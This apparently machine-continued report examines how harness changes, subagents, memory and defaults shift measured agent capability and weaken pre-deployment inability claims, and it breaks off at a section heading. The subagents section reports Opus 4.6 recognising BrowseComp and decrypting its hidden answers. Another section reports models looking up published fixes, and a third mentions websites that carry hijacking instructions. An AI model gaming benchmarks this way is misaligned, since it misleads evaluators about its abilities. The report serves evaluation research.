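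Checking is harder when the result is a pathogen design or a research plan, because it may take weeks of laboratory work to find out which of 20 candidates is any good. In a real cyberattack, the attacker can usually tell when an attempt has worked, but failed attempts may alert the defenders. OpenAI lists consistency among the skills that past severe attacks required, partly because it helps an attacker avoid discovery.

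Real attempts are also far from independent. On WebArena, which tests whether an agent can complete tasks on realistic websites, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 68.0% of the tasks with one attempt and 74.0% with five. If every attempt at every task had an independent 68% chance of success, five attempts would have raised the rate to 99.7%. Instead, the model mostly failed at the same tasks each time. Extra attempts do little to fix such failures, but a tool that removes their cause might make all five attempts succeed.

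### Subagents

A single agent does one thing at a time and keeps everything it learns in one context window. When it starts a subagent, it writes instructions for part of the task, and the harness runs the model on them in a new context. The subagent might read 50 web pages and send back one paragraph, which is all that gets added to the main agent's context. Other subagents can work on other parts of the task at the same time. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that search is essentially compression, and that subagents help by condensing what they find for the lead agent.

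Anthropic's 2025 post *How we built our multi agent research system* reports that a system with Opus 4 in the lead and the smaller Sonnet 4 as subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal research tasks. One task was to find all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, which splits easily into one search per company. The same post says that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from using more tokens, with subagents as a convenient way to do so.

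The gains in 2026 were smaller, partly because single agents had improved. In February, Opus 4.6 scored 86.6% on BrowseComp using a lead agent with subagents, about 2.8 points above the best single agent. On DeepSearchQA, where the agent has to compile complete lists of answers, it scored 92.5% with subagents and 91.3% as a single agent. The lead agent's only tool in these tests was the ability to start subagents.

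For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared a single agent with three designs:

- In the first, a lead agent hands out work and waits until every subagent has finished.
- In the second, a team of three, five or ten equal agents work on the task at once and send each other messages.
- In the third, a lead agent starts long-lived subagents and keeps working while they run.

All three beat the best single agent on BrowseComp, and the third reached the highest score, 93.3%. The team of ten scored 4.2 points more than a single agent with a limit of ten million tokens, and was 2.7 times as fast by Anthropic's calculation. Each of the ten agents had a limit of one million tokens, so the team had the same total limit as the single agent. A higher limit therefore can't explain the extra points, though the teams did use more of the tokens available to them.

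On ProgramBench, a team of five Mythos 5 agents scored 7.9 points higher than a single agent. Each agent on the team had the same one-million-token limit as the single agent, so the team had five times as many tokens in total. When Anthropic instead gave a single agent five rounds in succession, each with its own context, its score rose by about as much, from 84% to 93%. This suggests that the token budget mattered more than the teamwork on this test, although the team reached the same intermediate scores much sooner.

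Subagents undermine tests that limit effort per agent, such as the RNA test of Mythos 5.1. They also undermine the assumption that a large job takes a long time. With Opus 5, a team of ten agents worked through BrowseComp 5.9 times as fast as a single agent and scored 3.1 points higher. The speeds are calculated from token counts and tool running times, so they leave out delays such as queues for busy servers.

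Coordinating several agents also has drawbacks. On the easier BrowseComp questions, the typical speed-up for Mythos 5 was 0.8, meaning the team took longer than a single agent. In the design with long-lived subagents, each subagent sees only the lead agent's instructions and not the original task, so an ambiguous instruction can lead it to do the wrong work. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*, which describes the 2025 system, says that subagents are less effective when the parts of a task depend closely on one another, as in programming. The ProgramBench results suggest this is now less true. In those runs, each agent worked on its own copy of the code and shared changes through Git, the standard version-control system.

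Adding agents also gives a model more ways to get the right answer improperly. In *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning*, the blogger ypyl (2026) summarises a case in which the model identified the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the hidden answers. One such run used about 40.5 million tokens, 38 times the median. The rate of such unintended solutions was 0.87% with multiple agents and 0.24% with one. This difference is too small to account for most of the 2.8-point gain on BrowseComp, but a higher score with a stronger harness still needs a closer look before anyone treats it as higher capability.

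### Changed defaults

Some updates only change a setting. The most common settings control how much the model reasons before it acts, how many tokens it can use, and what it may do without approval.

Digital Applied (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 uses high reasoning effort by default and offers two higher levels. Raising a default changes what most users get, but it affects a claim that the model can't do a task only if the evaluators tested at the old default rather than at the maximum. More reasoning doesn't always help. Anthropic turned off extended thinking for Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp because the model did better without it. On the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one of Opus 5's solutions used up its whole output limit at maximum effort, and Anthropic had to run it again at a lower setting.

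Permissions can determine whether an agent can do a task at all. OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex without network access, then let users turn it on for each project and choose which sites the agent could reach. One reason was that an agent sometimes needs to install software that the user forgot to include. OpenAI says some useful work had been impossible without a network. The agent would have failed those tasks in an evaluation of the original product, whatever the model's ability. Network access could also make an agent less reliable, because it exposed the agent to websites with hidden instructions meant to hijack it.

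Anthropic has loosened Claude Code's defaults in smaller steps. In April, it stopped requiring users to approve certain harmless commands, removed the need for a special flag to use auto mode, and allowed the model to start built-in routines, such as a security review, by itself. A test in a sealed environment with no approval step would already cover the first two changes, but it would cover the third only if its harness included the same routines.

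### Memory

A model normally starts each session with no information from the previous one, so it has to work out again how a codebase fits together, which commands fail and what the user wants. Memory lets it skip some of that work.

In Anthropic's version for developers, memory is a folder of files outside the context window. At the start of a session, the model requests the folder's contents and the developer's software returns them. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a customer-service agent opens a file of guidelines, which says to address customers by their first names, and then helps with a ticket. The model can create, change or delete files as it works, and the remaining files are available at the start of the next session. The feature works with every Claude model since Claude 4, including some released before the feature existed.

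In the experiment on context editing described earlier, adding the memory tool increased the improvement from 29% to 39%. If both percentages are relative to the same baseline, adding memory raised performance by about 8% over context editing alone. Anthropic did not report a result for memory alone.

How much a model gains from memory depends on what it writes down and whether it reads its notes again. When Anthropic had its models play the card game Slay the Spire, access to memory files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Data Science Dojo, a training company, describes another test, in which models answered a series of questions, each in a separate session. Sonnet 4.6 saved notes about its failures and guesses but rarely looked at them. Opus 4.7 compiled a reference document but verified only 7% to 33% of its answers. In its strongest runs, Fable 5 investigated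 its failures, checked the answers, turned them into general rules and consulted those rules later. It verified answers for 73% of the questions.

A developer that used Opus 4.8 to estimate the value of memory would have underestimated it for Fable 5. These tests are also short compared with months of daily use, and they give little idea of when the gains level off.

Notes can also do harm, because a wrong conclusion in a memory file can mislead an agent in every later session, whereas a mistake that isn't saved disappears when the session ends. Even correct instructions can hurt performance when the model changes. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes guidance that users should consider removing older instructions and skills if the new model does better without them.

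### How memory changes an agent without a release

New tools, compaction and subagents arrive in a dated version of the product, which an evaluator can install and test. The memory feature arrives the same way, but the agent's notes then change every time someone uses it, and no changelog records what they contain. Two people with the same model snapshot and the same version of Codex can therefore have agents with quite different abilities by the end of the year.

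Pre-deployment evaluations normally start with an empty memory, so the agent may fail a 50-step task because of obstacles that any newcomer would hit. An agent that has worked on similar tasks for months may have notes on those obstacles, scripts that get past them and a description of the system it is working on. In the earlier illustration, if the notes prevented half of the agent's errors, its success rate would rise from 36% to 61%, with no change to the weights or the harness since the test.

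Reinstalling the release version does not bring that agent back. An evaluator would need a copy of the notes, and often the files and connected services they refer to. The notes are usually on the user's machine or servers and may contain private or confidential information. Testing with one user's notes would cover only one of a very large number of possible agents. An attacker's agent matters most for an inability claim, but attackers are the least likely to share their agents' notes.

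A skilled evaluator can approximate this situation by letting the agent practise on related tasks before the test, or by writing good notes for it. This gives some idea of what experience adds, but the evaluator must guess what months of work on a particular problem would teach the agent. That is hard for the same reason that foreseeing the best future harness is hard.

Permissions can accumulate in a similar way. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Code a command that searches a user's past sessions for harmless actions that often required approval and suggests a list of them to allow automatically. An installation used for months may therefore stop for approval much less often than a new one.

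Products with memory turned on carry information between interactions, so it is no longer true of them that "every interaction starts fresh", as the essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says of today's models. The essay's warning that evaluations of continually learning models have a "half-life" therefore also applies to an agent with memory, even though its weights stay fixed.

The essay's distinction between memory and weights is still useful because memory is much easier to inspect and undo. A developer can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful pattern from a model's weights. Memory files are mostly ordinary text, so a company that stores them could see what its agents have learned, subject to its users' privacy. When the files are on the user's own computer, the company may not know they exist.

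## How far a different harness has changed measured results

A product update often changes tools, context handling and instructions together, so adding up the gains from single components cannot give its overall effect. Researchers have instead run one model on the same tasks in two or more complete harnesses. The differences they found range from undetectable to more than 30 percentage points.

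### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

The evaluator METR scores agents by their time horizon, the time a human expert needs for tasks that the agent completes with a given probability. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR estimates time horizons from more than a hundred software tasks, which the agent attempts without human help.

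METR usually runs models in one of two general-purpose harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is little more than a basic loop in which the model acts and sees the result. In Triframe, one subagent suggests a strategy before every action, several others propose actions, and more subagents compare the proposals. The harness then carries out only the best-rated one. Some readers doubted METR's results because Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into making Claude Code and Codex good at programming. In February 2026, METR therefore measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared them with its earlier measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

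METR used a bootstrap to judge the differences. A computer drew many random samples from the existing results, with repeats allowed, and recalculated both time horizons for each sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have done somewhat worse, but researchers usually want at least 95% of samples to show the same harness ahead before they rule out chance.

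A share near 50% means that METR measured almost no difference between the two harnesses. But METR's time horizons have wide margins of error, so it could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

METR checked whether the test had been unfair to the products. It read transcripts of tasks on which they had done much worse than its own harnesses, found that its scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, and corrected those scores. It also worried that the token limits, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5, were too low, because the score of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the end. In a preliminary second measurement with 32 million tokens, the time horizon barely changed. Neither product did better than METR's own harnesses, although both steps should have favoured the products.

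Some doubts remain about METR's result. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 with extra training for programming, might have done better in Codex than GPT-5 did. METR doubts that it would have more than doubled the time horizon, but even a much smaller gain would be large. METR also thinks that minor changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could moderately improve results with both products. The test also came before many of the 2026 additions to Claude Code, including the scripts that coordinate hundreds of subagents. However, METR had seen no major improvement in earlier trials of product harnesses with Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the result does not depend on one pair of models.

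### Differences on a public leaderboard

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found much larger effects in their 2026 post *Just a Wrapper?*. They used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on benchmarks in fields including programming, science and web browsing. Each model typically runs in both the leaderboard's own general-purpose harness and a specialist harness designed for the benchmark.

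In the most extreme cases, agents in a specialist harness reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. The price of a given level of AI performance typically falls about tenfold a year, so one paper equates such a switch with roughly two years of progress. A more economical harness can also raise measured capability, because most tests have a budget. An agent that runs out of tokens before it finishes a task could succeed in a harness that uses fewer tokens.

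The paper also compares how much of the variation in scores the harness and the model could explain. Cost and benchmark alone accounted for about 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the harness to that prediction improved it more than adding the identity of the model did. This doesn't show that harnesses matter more than models in general, because the result depends on which harnesses and models are on the leaderboard. Most of the specialist harnesses also ran on only one benchmark, which makes their effects hard to separate from the benchmark's own.

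Most specialist harnesses raised accuracy on average, but some models did worse with them. On ScienceAgentBench, one specialist harness made models consistently cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning, a specialist harness helped some models and hurt others. Any two models had only about a 58% chance of ranking in the same order under both GAIA harnesses.

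Gundlach and colleagues call their analysis a first pass and acknowledge its limits. Many of their results compare alternative harnesses with the leaderboard's general-purpose one, and many of those alternatives would have looked even better against a baseline without tools. The specialist harnesses may fit their benchmarks too closely to work as well on other tasks. The data also don't follow harnesses over time, so they can't be used to estimate how fast harnesses improve, which a developer would need to know to forecast the effect of product updates.

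Some of the leaderboard's gaps in accuracy are very large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites the leaderboard's figures for a small set of programming tasks, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a harness called SWE-Agent and 34% in the general-purpose harness. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% respectively. The general-purpose harness is a poor one for programming if capable models lose at least half of their successes in it, so these gaps probably owe more to its weakness than to any special strength of SWE-Agent.

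### A controlled comparison with a 28-point gap

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled experiment and registered the hypotheses before collecting the data. Five models attempted 139 GAIA questions, three times each, in three harnesses. The first was ReAct. In the second, a planner divided up the task, an actor carried out the parts and a rater reviewed the progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then carried it out.

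Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between harnesses. On the harder of the two levels, it answered 56% of the questions correctly in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their harness. That was true of the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap for Opus 4.7 was only 3 points, but not on the harder ones. GPT-5.5's scores on the harder questions differed by only 6 points between harnesses.

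Starace calculated the 28-point gap without the many runs in the two planning harnesses that stopped because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's service. Counting those runs as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points. ReAct also had different tools from the planning harnesses, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. The two planning harnesses shared the same tools and did about equally well with Opus 4.7, so the difference in tools may account for much of the gap.

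Starace acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effects of the tools from those of the planning. The distinction matters for predicting which updates will change results the most. A developer who only wants to know whether an old test result still holds may not need it, since a product update can change both the tools and the planning.

### A new harness compared with a second run of the old one

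An agent doesn't always solve the same tasks when it is run again. Liu and Han (2026) point out in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that most published comparisons ran each combination of model and harness only once, so variation between runs may explain some of the reported gains. They cite an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues in which an unchanged agent's scores varied by up to 6 points across ten runs.

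Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, in OpenCode (a similar open-source product) and in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. They repeated many of the runs unchanged. Their main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects and requires the agent's fix to pass a set of tests.

On the 45 hardest tasks, each of which would take a human engineer at least an hour, switching to another harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of them, the same share as repeating the run in the same harness. Switching to another model changed 26%.

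No harness was consistently the best. Liu and Han compared pairs of harnesses running the same model on 445 easier tasks, and in eight of twelve comparisons they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points. But with Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses, apparently because it did not prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. The most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, and three to four times as much for another.

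Liu and Han cut their agents off from the web because, in early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published repair in 71% of their attempts. An update that adds web search could therefore raise an agent's score on a benchmark with published repairs without making the agent better at programming.

### The same model in successive versions of a product

The most direct evidence about updates would come from running one fixed model in every version of a product. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, did this with 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source coding agent. In each release, the same Qwen model attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, for 3,500 runs in all.

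The agent solved between 23% and 39% of tasks, depending on the release, with no significant upward trend, and one of the earliest releases scored highest. The average number of tokens per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones. The instructions and tool descriptions had grown by about 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns, resending all of that text to the model each time.

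Some of the spread in scores between releases must be due to chance. Two runs of the same release disagreed on about 12% of the tasks. With 50 tasks and two runs, that much random variation would make the scores of 35 identical releases span about ten points. The actual range was 16 points, so the releases probably did differ, but by less than 16 points.

Single updates sometimes coincided with sizeable changes in results. In one release, the score rose from 27% to 34%, possibly because of a five-line change to the default settings that control randomness in the model's output. Another release, published one day after its predecessor, used 52% more tokens and solved no more tasks. Every harmful change that the researchers traced had passed the project's automated checks.

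The experiment could have missed gains that would appear under other conditions. Each attempt was limited to ten minutes, which disadvantages a harness that takes more turns. An agent also has little use for memory, a browser or desktop control when fixing a bug from a written report. The model was fairly weak, solving under a third of the tasks on average, and a stronger one might have made better use of the newer releases.

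Liu and Han made a smaller comparison with a much stronger model, running Claude Opus 5 in a version of Claude Code from September 2025 and in one about a year newer. It solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks in the old version, and 35 or 36 in three runs of the new one. The score barely changed, but it had little room to rise. Every agent in the first round of their experiment had failed the same eight tasks, so 37 was close to a practical maximum. They also ran the old version only once. The clearest difference was that the old version cost less than half as much, mainly because it did not turn on extended reasoning by default.

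Such tests are rare partly because closed products can change in the middle of an experiment, as Claude Code did during the work on *SWE-Chain* (2026). *Claw-Eval* (2026) avoids product harnesses because nobody can reproduce a score once the product has been updated. *Permission Denied* (2026) instead fixed one version of Claude Code for its benchmark, but had to make an exception for Opus 5, which did not work in that version.

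### Updates that made Claude Code worse

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that lowered the quality of Claude Code's work in March and April 2026. The company took weeks to find the cause. Developers who used the models directly through the API were unaffected.

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of reasoning could make the program appear frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April.
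- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat on every later turn, so the model kept losing its reasons for what it was doing. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the models to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, no more than 100 in a final answer. It removed the instruction on 20 April, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

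Users complained long before Anthropic could explain the problem. Some cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks" (Fortune, 2026). At first, Anthropic did not reproduce the faults in its evaluations or through its staff's use of the product. It had tested the word limits for several weeks without seeing a decline, and found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations.

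Anyone who tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with default settings in late March would probably have underestimated it. The same model would have seemed more capable after the April repairs, which only undid Anthropic's own mistakes.

The best harness available to an attacker may be an old version, so a bad update doesn't make an inability claim any safer. An evaluator who tried only the latest release of Qwen Code would have missed the early release with the highest score. An inability claim can therefore fail even if a product shows no improvement on average, because one unusually good release is enough. (The highest of 35 noisy scores is partly luck, though, so an evaluator should repeat that run before relying on it.)

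### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline harness. METR compared the products with strong harnesses, whereas the leaderboard's general-purpose harness was much easier to beat. METR had tried both of its harnesses with both models in preliminary tests, and it used the pairings that seemed to work better. ReAct is simple, but a careful version of it can be very good. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), models in a simple ReAct harness matched or beat their developers' published scores, within the margin of error, in 61 of 66 cases.

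A badly connected harness can produce an even larger gap. Liu and Han cite a comparison by Zheng and colleagues in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. An update to a mature product is unlikely to raise scores that much on ordinary programming tasks, but it might on unusual tasks that the product's designers never considered. Many tests of dangerous capabilities consist of such tasks.

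Harnesses may also matter less on a given benchmark as models improve. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% on programming tasks, depending on the harness. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% in a far more elaborate harness. But high scores leave less room for differences, and the result for Opus 4.7 on GAIA's harder questions shows the opposite pattern. Stronger models may benefit less from a harness on tasks they have nearly mastered, but more on tasks that were previously too hard for them.

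The effect of changing the harness also depends on the kind of task. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested five models on several collections of tasks, and for four of the models, the best harness differed between collections. Most of the comparisons that found small differences used bug repairs, which an agent can do with a command line and a text editor. Those comparisons provide little evidence about updates that let an agent use a desktop, remember earlier sessions or work for several days.

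Another possible reason is that METR's agents worked alone. People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, correcting the agent's work along the way, and METR suggests that the products may be less suited to unattended tasks. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, even though there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed its four-step plan, identified the solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. A human user could have told it to start again. None of these experiments measured how much the products help a person who stays involved, as many attackers would.

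Training also makes a model work better in some harnesses than in others. A company that owns both the model and the product can train the model inside the product, and Gundlach and colleagues suspect this partly explains why Claude models did so well in Claude Code on one of the leaderboard's benchmarks. On *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long office-style tasks in several languages, Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, scored between 78.1% and 79.0% in all four harnesses. Other companies' models can do badly in Claude Code. In *ShellBench* (2026), a comparison from November, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 53.2% in Claude Code, about 8 points below its average across five harnesses.

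But a model does not always perform better in its developer's harness. In Liu and Han's experiment, Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

Mu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, argues that comparing harnesses with a fixed model confuses what a harness makes possible with how well the model has learned to use it. In Mu's experiments, some harnesses raised the best achievable performance but looked worse than the original when used with the existing model. After further training in the new harness, the agent beat the original in every such case. *CoTrace* (2026) shows a similar effect. One trained model solved 24.7% of a set of programming tasks in a standard harness and 35.0% in the harness developed alongside the model.

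An old snapshot may therefore gain little from a product update its developer designed for newer models, at least while the weights stay on the developer's servers. If the weights are public, anyone with enough skill and computing power can train the model to use the new harness. Testing only the unchanged model in the new harness would then underestimate what attackers could achieve.

### The shortage of evidence on dangerous capabilities

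Most of these experiments measured programming or general office work. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) came closest to measuring a dangerous capability, as it bears on claims that a model cannot automate AI research. It tested Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 AI research tasks in Claude Code, OpenCode and each model's own harness. No model's best-of-three score differed by more than 0.035 between harnesses. The average over three attempts varied more, and Kimi's rose by 0.055 when it moved from Claude Code to its own harness. The choice of harness seems to have affected how reliably the models did well more than the best scores they could reach.

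In cybersecurity, researchers have rarely changed the whole harness while keeping the model fixed. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), by government bodies from Britain, the EU and Australia, tested two open models on hacking challenges and varied the agents' settings, which is closer to testing single components. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) used product agents in simulated networks, but ran GPT-5.5 only in Codex and Opus 4.7 only in Claude Code, so the product's effect on either result is unknown. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tracked how success rose with spending, but only in a single ReAct design.

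Developers' own tests can be just as narrow. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the model's hacking tests used a minimal ReAct agent with two tools, a command line and Python. The agent had ten 15-minute attempts at each challenge. Results from programming suggest that such a simple harness is not necessarily bad, but nobody knows whether that holds for hacking, where specialist tools and long operations may matter more. There seem to be no comparable public experiments in biology.

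The invented developer's model from earlier solved 13 of 50 hacking challenges, against a threshold of 20. If a new harness adds 5 percentage points, which is in the upper range of Liu and Han's typical results, the model solves two or three more challenges and stays well below the threshold. If it adds 14 points, as OpenCode did with one DeepSeek model, the model solves 20 and reaches the threshold. If it adds the 28 points that Starace measured, the model solves 27. Nobody can say in advance which of these cases applies to a particular model, harness and set of challenges.

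The developer could also fail to notice the change. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks and one run per harness, a test would detect a real 13-point difference only about half the time. Reliably detecting a 5-point difference takes about 445 tasks, far more than the 50 in the example. Repeating each challenge many times, as OpenAI does, reduces the error from chance within a run, but it can't make up for having too few kinds of challenge.

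Testing with even one additional harness would give the developer some warning. Starace recommends running a benchmark in at least one alternative harness to see whether the score depends heavily on the first. To measure a system's maximum capability, as an inability claim requires, Gundlach and colleagues advise evaluators to try several harnesses and take the best result.

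## How a safety margin is meant to cover later improvements

Even if a developer tests an agent with several harnesses and uses the best one, later updates may improve on it. A developer that doesn't want to retest after every update can choose to say the agent lacks a capability only if its result is far below the capability threshold. The gap is a safety margin meant to cover improvements from months of new tools and subagents.

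The margin also has to cover error in the test itself, which can be as large as the whole margin. The hypothetical developer's agent solved 13 of 50 hacking challenges, seven short of the threshold of 20. If the 50 challenges are a random sample of the hacking tasks that matter, the usual 95% confidence interval for a score of 13 runs from about 8 to 20. The agent's real ability may therefore already be at the threshold, which would leave no room for product updates. The developer has to measure its margin from the upper end of the interval rather than from the score.

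### Expressing a gain as training compute

To choose a margin, a developer needs to know how much models tend to improve after training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure this in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They collected published results on post-training enhancements, which improve a model after its main training through better prompts, tools, harnesses or fine-tuning. The results were hard to compare because five points on a mathematics test may not represent the same progress as five points on a quiz.

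They therefore converted each result into a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with an amount of compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute C, with the enhancement.
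3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to match the second result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One example is Toolformer, a small language model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and one other tool. Its training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations, compared with about 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. A model without tools would therefore have needed more training compute than GPT-3 to match it, so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 20. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement despite having a translator, so the gain there was about 1.

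LATS, a harness that explores many possible sequences of actions before choosing one, is an example closer to today's products. On a programming test, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. However, LATS also used about 80 times as much compute to answer each question.

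Most of the enhancements the researchers could measure had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. The researchers had little confidence in any single figure, because they ran no experiments of their own and the inventors of an enhancement tend to report the benchmarks on which it does best. A high figure can also mean that extra training does little for that benchmark, which makes any alternative look good. The measure doesn't work when a model can't do the task at all without the enhancement. For example, no amount of training lets a model browse the web without a browser. Many of the features that Codex and Claude Code gained in 2026 enable tasks of this kind.

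Davidson and colleagues advised developers to treat test results as a lower bound and to add a "safety buffer", so that protective measures start below the dangerous level of capability. They cited Anthropic's 2023 rules, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts and reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

### What later evidence has done to these estimates

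Later work supports the finding that a single technique can improve a model as much as a great deal of extra training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same measure to models trained to reason at length before answering. It found a gain of roughly 10 on mathematics and science benchmarks, with estimates between 1 and 100. For the Claude models it studied, about half of the gain came from the extra training and half from letting the model think for longer. A product update can provide the gain from longer thinking, as long as the model already has the extra training.

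To set a margin, a developer needs to know how fast such gains accumulate, but no one has found a reliable rate. SaferAI, which works on risk assessment, tried to extend the 2023 survey into a trend over time. Its estimates were very rough and depended on many guesses and an ill-defined "average task", and it concluded that the data were insufficient. It recommended measuring gains directly on tests relevant to dangerous capabilities. The much newer leaderboard data from Gundlach and colleagues don't show such a trend either.

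Their data also suggest that there may be no single rate of improvement. The effects of harnesses differ between models, whereas most training improvements help nearly every model by a similar amount. The average gain may also be close to zero for some products, as Ben Sghaier and colleagues found with Qwen Code.

Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining enhancements brings diminishing returns, so that two enhancements with a gain of 5 each would together give less than 25. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think the returns depend on the harness. They expect simple tools to add less as models improve, but suggest that elaborate multi-agent systems can add more with a stronger model. They consider forecasting most promising for gains from extra computing power at the time of use, where researchers have begun to find regular scaling laws. Gains from harnesses are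 harder to extrapolate, and gains from restricted assets, such as a government's secret data on software flaws, harder still. They think it is currently difficult to base a safety decision on such forecasts.

One objection is that the underlying model still limits what any harness can achieve. If so, a fixed snapshot has a capability ceiling, and a large enough safety margin would never run out. One reply is that more people can reach dangerous capabilities as techniques spread, even if the ceiling stays where it is. This matters for society's overall risk, but it doesn't refute the idea of a ceiling for one snapshot. However, nobody knows how to measure that ceiling.

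### The forecast in Anthropic's policy, and its removal

In the first version of its safety framework, from September 2023, Anthropic set a sixfold safety buffer. If the figure referred to effective compute, the unit Anthropic used for the interval between tests, many of the enhancements in the 2023 survey would each have used up the whole buffer on the benchmarks that suited them best. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict precisely how large the buffer should be.

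The second version of the framework relied on a forecast instead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last revision of that version, required Anthropic to assess whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", and it linked to the paper by Davidson and colleagues. If Anthropic could not show that this was unlikely, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

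To make the case, Anthropic had to identify the main ways someone could cause harm, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked a skill, and try to get the model's best performance using the resources a realistic attacker would have. It also had to forecast informally how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would score on the same tasks in the next round of testing. That round was due after six months of accumulated improvements at the latest, so the margin had to last about half a year. Anthropic counted in months because it had no way to measure the improvements. It hoped to make the forecasts good enough to rely on when judging risk, which implies that they weren't yet.

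The clause did not cover two kinds of improvement. "Widely accessible" meant within reach of a moderately resourced group, without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information, so the clause excluded what a better-resourced attacker might build. It also excluded unexpected improvements. If someone outside Anthropic had published an unexpectedly good harness a month after release, Anthropic's claim would have remained true as worded even though the model had become dangerous.

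Anthropic should know its own product plans in advance, so if its engineers are about to ship scripts that coordinate hundreds of subagents, a forecast made a month earlier should allow for them. The policy counted better agent scaffolding among the improvements to consider, but its note on headroom did not mention updates to Claude Code. The note mentioned only two ways the model might change in the months after testing: someone might modify it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, or steal it.

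Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic no longer has to forecast how its models will score at the next test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised on 8 July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the models' capabilities, the safeguards around them and the remaining risk, and Anthropic wants it to stay applicable for several months. The company must also describe its plans for monitoring the risks.

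An assessment under the new policy therefore still has to remain valid through months of product updates, but Anthropic no longer has to state how much improvement it has allowed for. The change lost little precision because the old forecasts were informal. However, those forecasts did commit the company's staff to an expectation that someone could later compare with the result.

### METR's forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

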